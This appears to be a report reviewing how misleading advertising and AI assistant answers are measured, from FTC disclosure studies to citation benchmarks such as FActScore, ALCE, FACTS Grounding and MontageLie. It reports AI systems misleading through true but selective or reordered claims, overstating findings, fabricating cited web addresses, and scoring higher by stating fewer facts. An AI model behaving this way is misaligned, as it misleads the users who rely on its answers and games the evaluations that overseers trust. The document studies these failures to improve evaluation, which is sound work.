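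Each group had only about 34 people, so a difference had to exceed roughly 20 points to be statistically significant. For chronic pain, 79% of people who saw no disclosure expected the supplement to help at least half of users, compared with 68% of those who saw the disclosure that the testimonials "do not prove our product works". That 11-point drop could be real, because the experiment is good evidence against a large effect but can't rule out a modest one.

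The Tan Sheet's *Disclosure Statements In Testimonial Ads Largely Ineffective* and its related coverage report that two FTC-funded studies found such warnings in testimonial ads largely ineffective, and that the FTC later revised its guidelines to call for information on typical outcomes. This change makes sense because a warning only makes the reader doubt her belief, while a figure for the typical outcome gives her something to replace it with.

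Hastak and Murphy tested a disclosure of that kind in *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim* (2012). They interviewed 360 homeowners in shopping malls and kept the 344 who could identify the product. One group saw a print advertisement claiming that the windows were "proven to save up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. A second group saw the same advertisement without the words "up to". A third saw the original wording plus a box stating that the average owner saves about 25%.

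The words "up to" had almost no effect on how people understood the advertisement. Of those who saw the words, 48% thought the advertisement suggested that at least half of owners could expect to save about 47%. Without the words, the figure was 41%, and the difference wasn't significant.

The box had a mixed effect. Of the people shown it, 46% still thought the advertisement suggested that at least half of owners could expect savings of about 47%. Even among the 30 people who remembered the box and its figure, 43% gave that answer. Hastak and Murphy take this as a sign that the disclosure failed, but the answer could still be consistent with the box. If half of owners saved 47% and the other half saved 3%, the average would be 25%.

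The disclosure did better on beliefs that it directly contradicted. When interviewers asked for people's own opinions, 26% of those who saw the "up to" version without the box thought that all or almost all owners would save about 47%, compared with 13% of those who saw it with the box. The share who put the average saving between 45% and 50% fell from 40% to 26%. Even after this improvement, about a quarter of the people who had just looked at an advertisement that stated the correct average gave a figure nearly twice as high.

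When the FTC published the results, it advised advertisers who use "up to" claims to have evidence that consumers are likely to achieve the maximum under normal circumstances, which would make the box unnecessary.

Both experiments used printed material, with the disclosure on the same page as the claim, so they don't measure what people do with a link. A condition on a linked page has a further disadvantage, because the reader has to open the page to see it.

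### What surveys can distort

Closed questions can lead people to an answer. In the windows study, Hastak and Murphy included two statements to catch people who agree with anything. They found that 20% of people agreed that the windows came with free installation and 10% agreed that they were burglar-proof. They subtracted the average, 15 points, from the 61% who believed that the company had tested its savings claim, which left 46%. Without that step, they would have overstated the share of people who believed this by about a third.

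People interviewed in malls also pay unusually close attention to the advertisement. Mazis's participants watched the commercial twice, and he removed those who couldn't name the product, as Hastak and Murphy did with people who couldn't identify the windows. Leibowitz approved of Mazis's exclusions because inattentive people were unlikely to buy the belt. But such surveys may overstate how well a disclosure works at home, where people are half-listening, so a disclosure that fails in the survey is unlikely to do better there. Frederick's pop-ups had the opposite weakness, since people in a hurry to reach a web page may type anything. Those careless answers should be about equally common in both groups, so they distort the difference between the groups less than they distort a raw percentage.

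Researchers also have to decide how much material to show respondents. In a survey about an assistant's answer, they would have to choose whether people could open the links, the same problem that the missing back label raised in the Pantene survey.

A survey does not necessarily settle a dispute over what an advertisement conveys. In the TurboTax case, the FTC's administrative judge reviewed copy tests from Intuit's market research and a survey by the agency's expert. Intuit then argued on appeal to the Commission that the judge was wrong to rely on the expert's survey.

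Tribunals do without surveys when an advertisement's meaning is plain enough. Leibowitz cited Zauderer, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a law firm that advertised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. Those clients could still owe costs, and many people don't know that lawyers distinguish costs from fees. The Court considered the risk of deception so "self-evident" that the state didn't have to survey the public. Telebrands objected that such readings depend on what happens to be in the commissioners' minds. Leibowitz answered that a court can look at the advertisements for itself, and that a company that disagrees with the Commission's reading can run its own copy test.

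## Tests that check each claim against its citation

Unlike copy tests, most evaluations of grounded assistants involve no readers. The evaluator splits an answer into claims, finds the passage cited for each one, decides whether the passage supports the claim, and averages the results. A language model usually does the splitting and judging.

These tests are good at finding claims that no source supports but much worse at finding answers that mislead through supported claims, partly because of what the judges look for and partly because of how the scores are averaged.

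### Where the method came from

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement passes if an ordinary listener would agree that, according to the source, the statement is true. Raters judge what the statement means in context. If someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "25 years old", the raters check the full claim that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The test doesn't check whether the source is right.

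AIS raters gave one yes or no for the whole output, so a single bad detail failed it. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives partial credit, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average and often mixed supported and unsupported ones. It splits each text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and calculates the share that a chosen source supports. When people checked biographies against Wikipedia this way, ChatGPT scored 58% and Perplexity, which searches the web, scored 71.5%.

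The FActScore formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every fact matters equally. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they fit these assumptions reasonably well. An answer about money fits the last assumption badly, since the reader may care about only one sentence.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a benchmark called ALCE to score the citations themselves. It treats each sentence as a statement, and its judge is a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. ALCE has two citation measures:

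- Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, read together, fully support. A statement with no citation scores 0.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that score 1. A citation scores 0 if its statement failed the recall test. It also scores 0 if it is irrelevant, which means that its passage doesn't support the statement alone and the statement's other citations support it without that passage.

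Suppose a sentence cites three pages. Two support it only when combined, and the third adds no support. The sentence has a recall of 1, and its citations have an average precision of 2/3.

### Scoring the gym answer

The gym answer has three sentences, on cancelling, refunds and the online form. Each links to the gym's page, which allows refunds only of the joining fee and only within 10 days.

If the judge accepts all three sentences, citation recall is 3/3, or 100%. Each citation supports its sentence on its own, so none is irrelevant, and citation precision is also 100%. With one fact per sentence, the FActScore formula gives 100% as well.

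A stricter judge might reject "refunds are available". Recall would then fall to 2/3, or 67%, and so would precision, because a citation gets no credit when its statement fails. A recall of 67% wouldn't look alarming, since ChatGPT averaged about 74% in one of Gao and colleagues' main tests. The harmless sentence about the online form also counts as much as the sentence about money.

Citations on trivial details can distort the average further. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer about how long Gabby spends in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The answer has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice" but none on "three months", which is what the user asked for.

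An earlier variation of the gym answer quoted the 10-day limit, but only after several paragraphs about the form. If it also said that refunds are available "in some cases", even a strict judge could not reject any of its claims, and it would score 100%. A good answer that told the member at the start that she would get nothing back would get the same score.

The scores can't distinguish these answers because each score is an average over claims judged separately. Reordering the claims doesn't change the average, so a misleading lead doesn't lower the score. Zheng, Lapata and Pan's rearranged story of partner violence relies on this. A condition the assistant left out doesn't affect the average either, unless the judge counts its absence against a claim the answer does make. Leaving out a caveat can even protect the score, since any added claim might fail. Min and colleagues acknowledge that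 a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts.

ALCE partly addresses this by measuring correctness separately. For questions that need an explanation, Gao and colleagues generated three key claims per question and checked whether the answer contained them. If the 10-day limit were one of the key claims for the gym question, the assistant would lose marks for correctness while keeping its perfect citation scores. A system that copies the first two sentences of its top search result and cites that result also gets almost perfect citation scores, but it does badly on correctness because it covers so little.

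### Would a strict judge reject "refunds are available"?

Under the original AIS instructions, raters should mark an output "not fully attributable" if misleading wording, a small change of detail or "missing important context" makes it misrepresent the source. The gym answer is missing important context by any ordinary standard, so the instructions suggest that raters should mark it this way.

The formal definition is less clear. Raters must restate a sentence so that it makes sense without the conversation but is true under the same conditions. If they restate the gym sentence as "refunds are available to a member who joined three months ago", the page contradicts it. But "refunds are available" is already a complete sentence, unlike "25 years old", which needs the question to complete its meaning. It can be true even if this member gets nothing, so a rater could reasonably restate it as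 "the gym offers refunds" and pass it.

The verdict therefore depends on what the judge is given and how strictly it applies the instructions. ALCE's judge is given only the sentence and the cited passages, not the question, and would probably accept the sentence because the gym does refund some people. A judge given the member's question and the AIS instructions would probably reject it. Human raters might well disagree with each other. When Rashkin and colleagues compared trained raters with experts, most disagreements involved vague wording, and the raters were more lenient than the experts.

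Splitting an answer into small facts can also separate a claim from its condition. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that states France's population "as of 2026" and "excluding overseas departments". A checker that sees only the number may compare it with a figure for another year or territory. Similarly, a good answer saying that refunds are available within 10 days of joining could become the claim "refunds are available".

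Liu and colleagues keep each condition attached to its claim and score the two parts separately. Their scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies correlated at about 0.9 with scores based on human checking. Their method protects an assistant that states a condition but doesn't penalize one that omits it. The good gym sentence (two supported parts out of two) and the misleading one (one out of one) both get full scores.

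### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), from Google researchers, tests whether models stick to a document they are given. The model receives the document with the request and is told to use nothing else, so there are no links to check. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of such benchmarks, the test has 1,719 examples from fields such as medicine, law and finance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash led the early results with 83.6%.

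*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), published that December, presents the second version, which uses the same examples with new judges and new instructions for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and the newer Gemini 3 Pro, all between 69% and 70%. Because the judging changed, the drop from 83.6% doesn't mean that models got worse. Companies have since replaced most of these models.

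An answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. For the gym answer, this rule is better than averaging because a strict judge would fail the whole answer instead of giving it 67%.

The judges also disqualify answers that don't properly address the request, because a model could otherwise get a high score by saying almost nothing. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell and is told only that the company "faced challenges". This rule is the only part of the score that directly penalizes omissions. It might catch "refunds are available", which is nearly as vague, but the judges look for evasion, and the gym answer reads like a direct reply. The score doesn't penalize a misleading opening if the rest of the answer is complete and grounded.

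FACTS Multimodal, another test in the same suite, checks for omissions more directly. Its questions are about images, and people list the essential facts for each one. An answer must include those facts without contradicting any. An evaluator could do the same for the gym question by listing the 10-day limit as essential, though someone would first have to decide what this member needed to know.

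### CiteEval and SourceCheckup

*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that support alone is a poor measure of a citation's quality. In one example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the sentence, but a physics book would be a better source. The paper therefore gives its judge the question, the whole answer and every retrieved passage, including those the answer didn't cite. The judge suggests citations to add or remove, then rates the original ones from 1 to 5.

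The researchers tested Llama-3-70b and GPT-4o, both now old models, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Llama-3-70b scored 0.91 and GPT-4o scored 0.90. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.95 when the researchers ignored sentences without citations.

CiteEval's judge has enough information to detect the missing refund condition, but its task is to rate the citations. It can give "misleading" as a reason for removing a citation, but here the word means that the cited passage is irrelevant. The gym's page is relevant to all three sentences, so a judge that accepts them as supported would give each a 5. The score has no penalty for a misleading lead, and a missing condition affects it only if the judge decides that the sentence lacks full support.

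In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used SourceCheckup to test medical answers claim by claim. They had GPT-4 write questions based on medical web pages and Reddit posts, then put the questions to several models. They split the answers into statements and compared every statement with every source in the same answer. A statement counts as supported if any of those sources supports it, even if the answer cited that source for a different sentence. An answer counts as fully supported only if all its statements are supported.

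The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

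Those are serious failures, but SourceCheckup would miss others. If a parent asks about a children's medicine and the answer gives the usual dose without saying that it depends on weight, the cited source may still fully support the statement. SourceCheckup's formulas don't penalize omitting the condition or putting the usual dose first. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and what she intends to do. SourceCheckup tests the first two. The parent's problem is closer to the third, although her answer is inadequate even if the source is adequate.

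### Deep-research reports

Deep-research systems run many searches and write long reports with citations. DeepResearch Bench, a common test of these systems, has 100 tasks in 22 fields and two sets of scores, FACT and RACE. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FACT as measuring whether the cited pages support the claims and how many useful citations a report contains, and RACE as comparing the report with one written by experts. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports FACT citation accuracies from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

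FACT doesn't penalize a missing condition unless the judge treats it as a failure of support. RACE might, because it scores how comprehensively a report covers its topic. But that score combines many things, so readers can't tell whether a system lost points for omitting a crucial exception or some minor background. Neither score specifically penalizes a misleading opening. Developers also don't always publish both scores. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (September 2026) gives RACE results but not FACT results.

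Results on other benchmarks suggest that citations remain a weak point. On DRACO, whose 100 tasks are based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* found that between 3% and 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated, and warns that tests of whether sources support claims overestimate reliability if they assume every address is real.

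How a test treats partial support can change its result a lot. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) examines ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for reports on scientific literature. The benchmark counts a citation toward precision if it fully or partially supports its claim, but counts a claim toward recall only if it is fully supported. If a judge graded "refunds are available" as partially supported, the gym answer would get 100% for precision and 67% for recall, so a company that advertised only the precision score would be hiding the problem.

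*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most promising recent design. Its judge model can call a second model to check a claim against the cited page. The second model searches further if necessary and reports how far the evidence supports the claim. For the gym answer, it should report that the support covers only the joining fee and the first 10 days. The judge could then count that against the answer.

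The judge requests this check only for claims that seem likely to affect the evaluation, and the result feeds into broader ratings instead of producing its own score. Those ratings also cover a report's organization and clarity, so a badly placed condition might lower them, but Wu, Zhu and colleagues don't measure what readers conclude from the opening. In their November 2026 results, GPT-6 in ChatGPT Deep Research scored 93 out of 100 for responsiveness, which covers meeting the requirements of the task, but a report can score highly on responsiveness and still have a misleading first paragraph.

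### How reliable the automated judges are

Automated judges do fairly well at comparing one statement with one source. Three doctors checked 284 of SourceCheckup's statement-source pairs, and GPT-4's verdicts matched their majority verdict 88% of the time, which was higher than the doctors' average agreement with one another. ALCE's much smaller judge matched human verdicts about 85% of the time for recall and 78% for precision.

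Judging a whole answer against a long document is harder. Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges for FACTS Grounding on 320 answers that people had rated. They published rates that can be converted into approximate counts for the two judges they chose.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught, of 68 | Grounded answers wrongly failed, of 252 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 72% |
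| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 76% |
| Approving every answer | 0 | 0 | 79% |

Gemini missed more than half of the ungrounded answers. GPT-5 caught about two-thirds of them but wrongly failed more than a quarter of the good answers. Because most of the answers were good, a judge that approved everything would have agreed with people more often than either model did, but it would have caught no ungrounded answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to good and ungrounded answers.

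Errors of this size also shift the scores. People approved 79% of the 320 answers, but the two judges together would have given them an average of about 70%, so a leaderboard score near 70% may understate how many answers people would accept. Rankings may be more reliable than scores if the judges make similar mistakes for every model, but a gap of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is better.

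People's ratings of citations also depend on more than whether the source supports the statement. Xu, Qi and colleagues found that an ALCE-style recall measure correlated only 0.41 with human ratings of individual statements, compared with 0.73 for their own method. For whole answers, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.67. Part of their method's advantage is expected, because its judge followed the same rating guidelines as the human raters.

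None of these comparisons measures how well a judge predicts what a reader will conclude from an answer. A judge could agree perfectly with experts about whether each source supports its claim and still pass an answer that leaves most readers with a false belief.

### Whether the model used the page it cites

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the page supports the statement. It is also faithful if the model retrieved the page and the page influenced the statement. If a model states from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful. An evaluator can't tell from the answer alone whether a citation is faithful.

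Some systems produce unfaithful citations by design, because they write the answer first and then search for pages to attach to it. ALCE, CiteEval and SourceCheckup would score a supporting page the same whether the system used it to write the answer or found it afterward.

The difference matters to a developer trying to fix the gym answer. If the model read the page and left out the 10-day limit when summarizing, better instructions for summarizing might help. If it wrote "refunds are available" because many gyms offer them, and then added the citation, those instructions probably wouldn't help much. A developer who controls the documents could test for this by changing the page to rule out all refunds. If the model still wrote that refunds are available, it probably hadn't relied on the page.

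### The case for checking claims

One advantage of claim-level tests over surveys and legal judgment is their lower cost. Xu, Qi and colleagues spent $37,800 on human ratings for 1,200 answers. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check one short biography, so human checks of the 6,500 biographies they later scored automatically would have cost $26,000. Their automated estimates of a model's overall score were within two percentage points of the human result. According to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), small models built to check whether a source supports a claim can match large ones at a fraction of the cost.

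The tests are also easy to repeat. A developer can reuse the same questions, documents and judge after every change to a system. Commercial judge models change or disappear, but researchers can keep a copy of an open one. For this reason, *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version of Min and colleagues' method.

When an answer fails, the evaluator knows which sentence failed and which page to compare it with. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) extends this to deep-research systems in which several models share the work. In one case, the model that collected notes had cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter, but the model that assembled the report dropped the citation when it paraphrased the note. A survey of readers could not have traced the fault to that step. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* applies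 the same approach to medical answers, so a doctor can trace each statement to its source.

Perhaps the strongest argument for these tests is that they don't depend on assumptions about the reader. American and Canadian courts disagree about how trusting or attentive an ordinary consumer is, and the result of a copy test depends on whom the researcher recruits. Two people who disagree about whether a page supports a sentence can open the page and argue about its wording. That won't settle every case, as "refunds are available" shows, but it narrows the dispute. A strict judge given the member's question could point the developer to the second sentence and the 10-day limit missing from it. If a survey found that many readers expected a refund, it would show that the answer misleads, but the developer would still have to work out why.

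## Tests for text that is true in its parts and misleading as a whole

When sources support every sentence of an answer, checking each claim separately finds no error, even if the answer misleads as a whole. Several research groups have therefore tested whole texts, or compared a short text with the longer one it is based on. Their tests cover events presented in a false order, missing conditions, one-sided selection and overstated certainty.

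### True events in a false order

MontageLie, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, tests whether automated evaluators can detect a false story made of true events, like the one in which a woman's outing seems to set off her partner's violence. About half of its 1,303 items come from television transcripts with human-written recaps, and the rest come from literary texts with summaries. The source texts average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260.

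For each item, GPT-4o-mini split the correct summary into a list of events in chronological order. The researchers shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new text from it, adding one event at a time as if it had happened next. They told the model to leave out unnecessary transitional phrases, so the false order should come mostly from the sequence of sentences rather than from words such as "afterwards".

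Each correct summary has four lies, one at each level of difficulty. The level depends on how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. Ten events make 45 pairs. An easy lie reverses 36 to 40 of them, and an extreme lie reverses 3 to 6. A lie with fewer reversals is harder to detect because it stays closer to the true story.

The model also retold every summary and every lie with devices such as flashback. A true story told out of order is still true, so an evaluator can't pass the test by penalizing every text that departs from the source's order.

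Two people reviewed a sample of 200 lies and found that, at every level, at least 96% differed in meaning from the correct summary and at least 98% kept its events unchanged. The reviewers didn't judge whether the difference mattered, so some of the lies may be harmless. Because the researchers made the lies on purpose, the benchmark doesn't measure how often assistants reverse events by accident.

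Zheng and colleagues report results as AUC-ROC, the chance that an evaluator gives a randomly chosen correct text a higher score than a randomly chosen lie, with ties counting as half. An evaluator that always ranks the correct text higher gets 100, and one that scores at random gets 50.

| Level | Pairs of events in the wrong order | FActScore | GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text | DoveScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
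| Easy | 80–90% | 50.85 | 68.77 | 69.06 |
| Medium | 55–65% | 51.06 | 66.39 | 68.27 |
| Hard | 30–40% | 50.24 | 63.17 | 65.80 |
| Extreme | 5–15% | 49.65 | 58.57 | 57.87 |
| Average | | 50.45 | 64.23 | 65.25 |

FActScore, which splits a text into small facts and calculates the share that a source supports, did about as well as chance. Its checker in this experiment was GPT-4o-mini. The same model averaged 64.23, the best result of any existing evaluator, when it compared the whole text with the source. The model could therefore detect some of the false stories, but splitting the text removed the information it needed. Evaluators that check one sentence at a time scored between 51.6 and 56.6.

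### What DoveScore adds

DoveScore is the researchers' own attempt to keep the detail of claim checking without losing the order. It separates facts about events, such as a resignation, from descriptive facts that don't depend on time, such as the number of hearts an octopus has. It checks each fact against the source. Then it lists the supported events twice, in the order in which they happened according to the source and according to the text under test, and compares the two lists. The formula is:

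DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

E is the share of event facts that the source supports, and D is the same share for descriptive facts. O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order, and α is the share of all facts that are event facts.

Suppose a summary has eight events and two descriptive facts, all supported by the source, but puts seven of the 28 pairs of events in the wrong order. O is then 0.75, and the score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.80. FActScore would give the same summary a perfect 1.

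DoveScore beat FActScore by almost 15 points on average. It beat GPT-4o-mini's reading of the whole text by only one point, and it did slightly worse on the extreme lies. Its main advantage over a single overall score is that it shows a developer whether the facts or their order caused a low result.

DoveScore would not help with most of the other misleading answers in earlier sections. The gym answer contains no sequence of events to check. The mushroom answer would pass despite its late warning, because DoveScore compares the order of events, not the order in which the reader learns of them.

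All the evaluators are old models, including GPT-4o-mini (from 2024) and Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models, so 64 is probably a poor guide to how well a current model would do by reading the whole text. FActScore's result should remain valid for longer, because even a perfect checker would approve every true fact in both the correct summaries and the lies, and the resulting ties would leave the score at exactly 50.

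### Findings stated more broadly than the papers state them

Summaries can also mislead by dropping the limits on a finding. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

Under one test, a conclusion counts as generalized if it describes a whole category without any quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), reports a result in the present tense, or recommends an action. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, taken weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and left out the doses, the duration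 and the comparison with a placebo.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained one far more often, and for most models the problem got worse when the researchers told them not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Generalized conclusions after a simple request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
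| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across all the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Nobody has established why the request had this effect. Overall, none of the three Claude models in the study differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalized.

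Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts generalized about as often as the articles did. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). A ratio of odds exaggerates the difference in percentages. If 40% of the expert summaries had contained such a conclusion, for example, a ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries did. The experts were also writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalized more often.

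The study measures changes in wording, which don't always matter. It counts changing "surgery was associated with less cancer" to "surgery is associated with less cancer" as a generalization, but many readers would draw the same conclusion from both. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader statements or ask readers what they took from them. The dulaglutide summary is a stronger example, because a doctor could act on it without learning which doses the trial tested. A strict claim check would probably reject that sentence, while a lenient one would accept it, as with "refunds are available".

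### Comparing a preview with the full article

For omissions, *What's Left Unsaid?* comes closer to measuring what readers take away. A model writes what someone would understand from a news preview alone, then what the full article supports. It labels the preview misleading if the missing information substantially changes what seems to have happened or what the event implies.

The researchers built a set of 6,000 previews this way, half of them misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labeled the previews independently, and the researchers kept only those the models agreed on. Three people who checked the test portion mostly agreed with the labels. Of the misleading previews, 67% were misleading because they left out background or conditions.

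Qwen3-VL-235B, the best open model without special training, caught 76% of the misleading previews and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. A much smaller model from the same family caught only 42%. After training on the researchers' labels and explanations, the smaller model caught 88% but wrongly flagged 16% of the sound previews.

At those error rates, many warnings would be wrong when misleading texts are rare. Suppose 50 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are misleading and the models do as well on answers as on previews. The large model would catch 38 of the 50 and wrongly flag 38 good answers, so half of its warnings would be false alarms. The small trained model would catch 44 and wrongly flag 152. Either model could help choose answers for a person to review, but neither could reliably estimate how often the assistant misleads people.

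The agreement filter also makes the test easier than real use because it removes borderline previews. It could easily remove an answer like "refunds are available", on which careful judges might disagree.

When researchers gave models a correct explanation of what a misleading headline omitted, the models repaired between 82% and 95% of headlines in free rewriting, compared with 17% when they were told only that the headline was misleading. An evaluator who judges a text misleading should therefore also explain what it omits.

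### Mixed evidence and one-sided verdicts

To detect a one-sided answer, an evaluator must first recognize that there is evidence on both sides. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this with 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims and evidence from the web. People had labeled the evidence for each claim as conflicting or cherry-picked.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models could have answered "conflicting" but answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 96%.

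Four recent models, tested individually, chose one side for 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims, even though the instructions defined the conflicting label in detail, gave three examples and forbade models from reducing such cases to one side. In a separate session, Xu asked the models whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two models that gave usable results recognized the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims on which they had earlier taken a side.

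Some of these errors may be defensible. "Refutes" is a reasonable verdict if one takes the mask claim to be about healthy people, and Xu acknowledges that nobody has independently validated the conflicting labels. But the difference between the two sessions suggests that an evaluator should separately ask a judge model whether five phone reviews disagree before asking it whether a summary of them is fair.

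### Open questions that sound already answered

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on current models. It uses 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a 2026 conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and reviewers had accepted them as new, so the questions were probably open beforehand. Each model searched for earlier papers, with the paper that answered the question excluded, and told an imagined researcher whether anyone had studied the question. In a separate session, the same model read the same earlier papers and had to answer yes or no.

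GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. Most answers acknowledged that the question was open, then described related work as having answered most of it. All six systems in the main experiment had a gap of at least 30 percentage points between their judgments and their answers.

Unsupported claims explain part of the gap. The answers contained 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of them were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims, so a careful claim check would catch most of these errors.

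The rest of the misleading impression is harder to trace to any one claim. In a version of the test where all six systems read the same papers, Zyskind asked them to state their judgment first. The opening then matched the separate judgment 91% of the time, but the share of answers that were clear as a whole rose only from 52% to 63%, because later descriptions of related work still made the question sound partly answered. An evaluator therefore can't approve an answer based on a good first sentence alone. Advertising usually has the reverse problem, where accurate text fails to correct a misleading headline.

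A stricter remedy worked better. Zyskind built each answer from a template that stated the model's separate judgment and then, using its own checks of the papers, explained what the closest paper left unanswered. For Astra, the share of clear answers rose from 8% to 95%.

More capable models may not solve the problem by themselves. Across 22 models that received the same papers, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but also had larger gaps between their judgments and their answers.

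### Why support does not rule out misleading

Checking each statement more accurately would not be enough, because a source can support what a sentence states without supporting what readers infer from it. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) makes this argument about systems that translate claims into formal logic and accept those that follow from premises known to be true.

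Suppose the only premise is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%, because an "or" statement is true whenever one half is true. But someone who reads this will think that other countries may face an increase, which nothing in the premise supports.

Ordinary sentences can have the same effect. Chan and colleagues give the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." If John had made up his mind before the fight, both halves are true, but most readers will think the fight came first and contributed to the decision. MontageLie does the same thing over several paragraphs.

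In *SoK*, a survey of 121 works relevant to formal fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) accept that the methods they review have a real limit, because logically sound text can still mislead. Logical soundness depends on what the sentences mean (semantics), while misleadingness depends on what people infer when someone uses them (pragmatics). The survey also notes that splitting a text into smaller claims may preserve its truth but lose what it implies.

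Kekatos and colleagues think the objection is weaker for claims about arithmetic, and they cite a system for financial claims that accepted none of 600 incorrect claims. That result is impressive, but the system checked for wrong figures, and a claim with a correct figure can still mislead, as the one about the cracker with "one-third less fat" could.

In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) found signs of the problem in text written by models. They had three small models retell about 2,000 news articles, both as summaries and as stories with an assigned narrator. In one part of the study, 562 of 1,445 stories contained nothing that contradicted the article. An AI judge found that 34% of those 562 still distorted who was responsible, as when "the army burned the village" becomes "the village burned".

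The 34% is probably too high, because two judges agreed on a distortion in only 27 of the 562 stories. Such agreement was much rarer for summaries (0.4%) than for stories (6.4%), and an assistant's answers usually resemble summaries. When the three researchers relabeled cases the judges had split on, they mostly disagreed about whether the narrator's perspective justified the change.

Chan and colleagues propose claim expansion, in which a language model lists the conclusions readers are likely to draw from a statement and the system checks each one against the source. For the gym answer, the list should include "a member who joined three months ago can get some money back", which the gym's page contradicts.

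This turns the question of whether an answer misleads into whether the inferences readers would draw from it are supported. Checking claims can settle that if the list of inferences is right, but getting the list right is the difficult part. Chan and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, and they recognize that a model may invent inferences that no reader would make.

### Models in place of readers

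Yi offers some evidence that models can predict what readers will infer. Yi collected 2,216 public messages that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Five models received each message with a short description of its context, but without the fact-check, and wrote the likely interpretation. Depending on the model, between 84% and 97% of these interpretations fully matched the reference interpretation, and Claude Fable 5 did best.

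The models were much worse at identifying how a message misled, for instance by omission or exaggeration. The best score was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights every category equally. Only 63 of the messages weren't misleading, so the test gives little evidence about false alarms.

Yi's high match rates are less informative than they look because they measure agreement with reference interpretations that a model proposed. People checked whether those interpretations followed from the message, but nobody asked the messages' actual readers what they had concluded.

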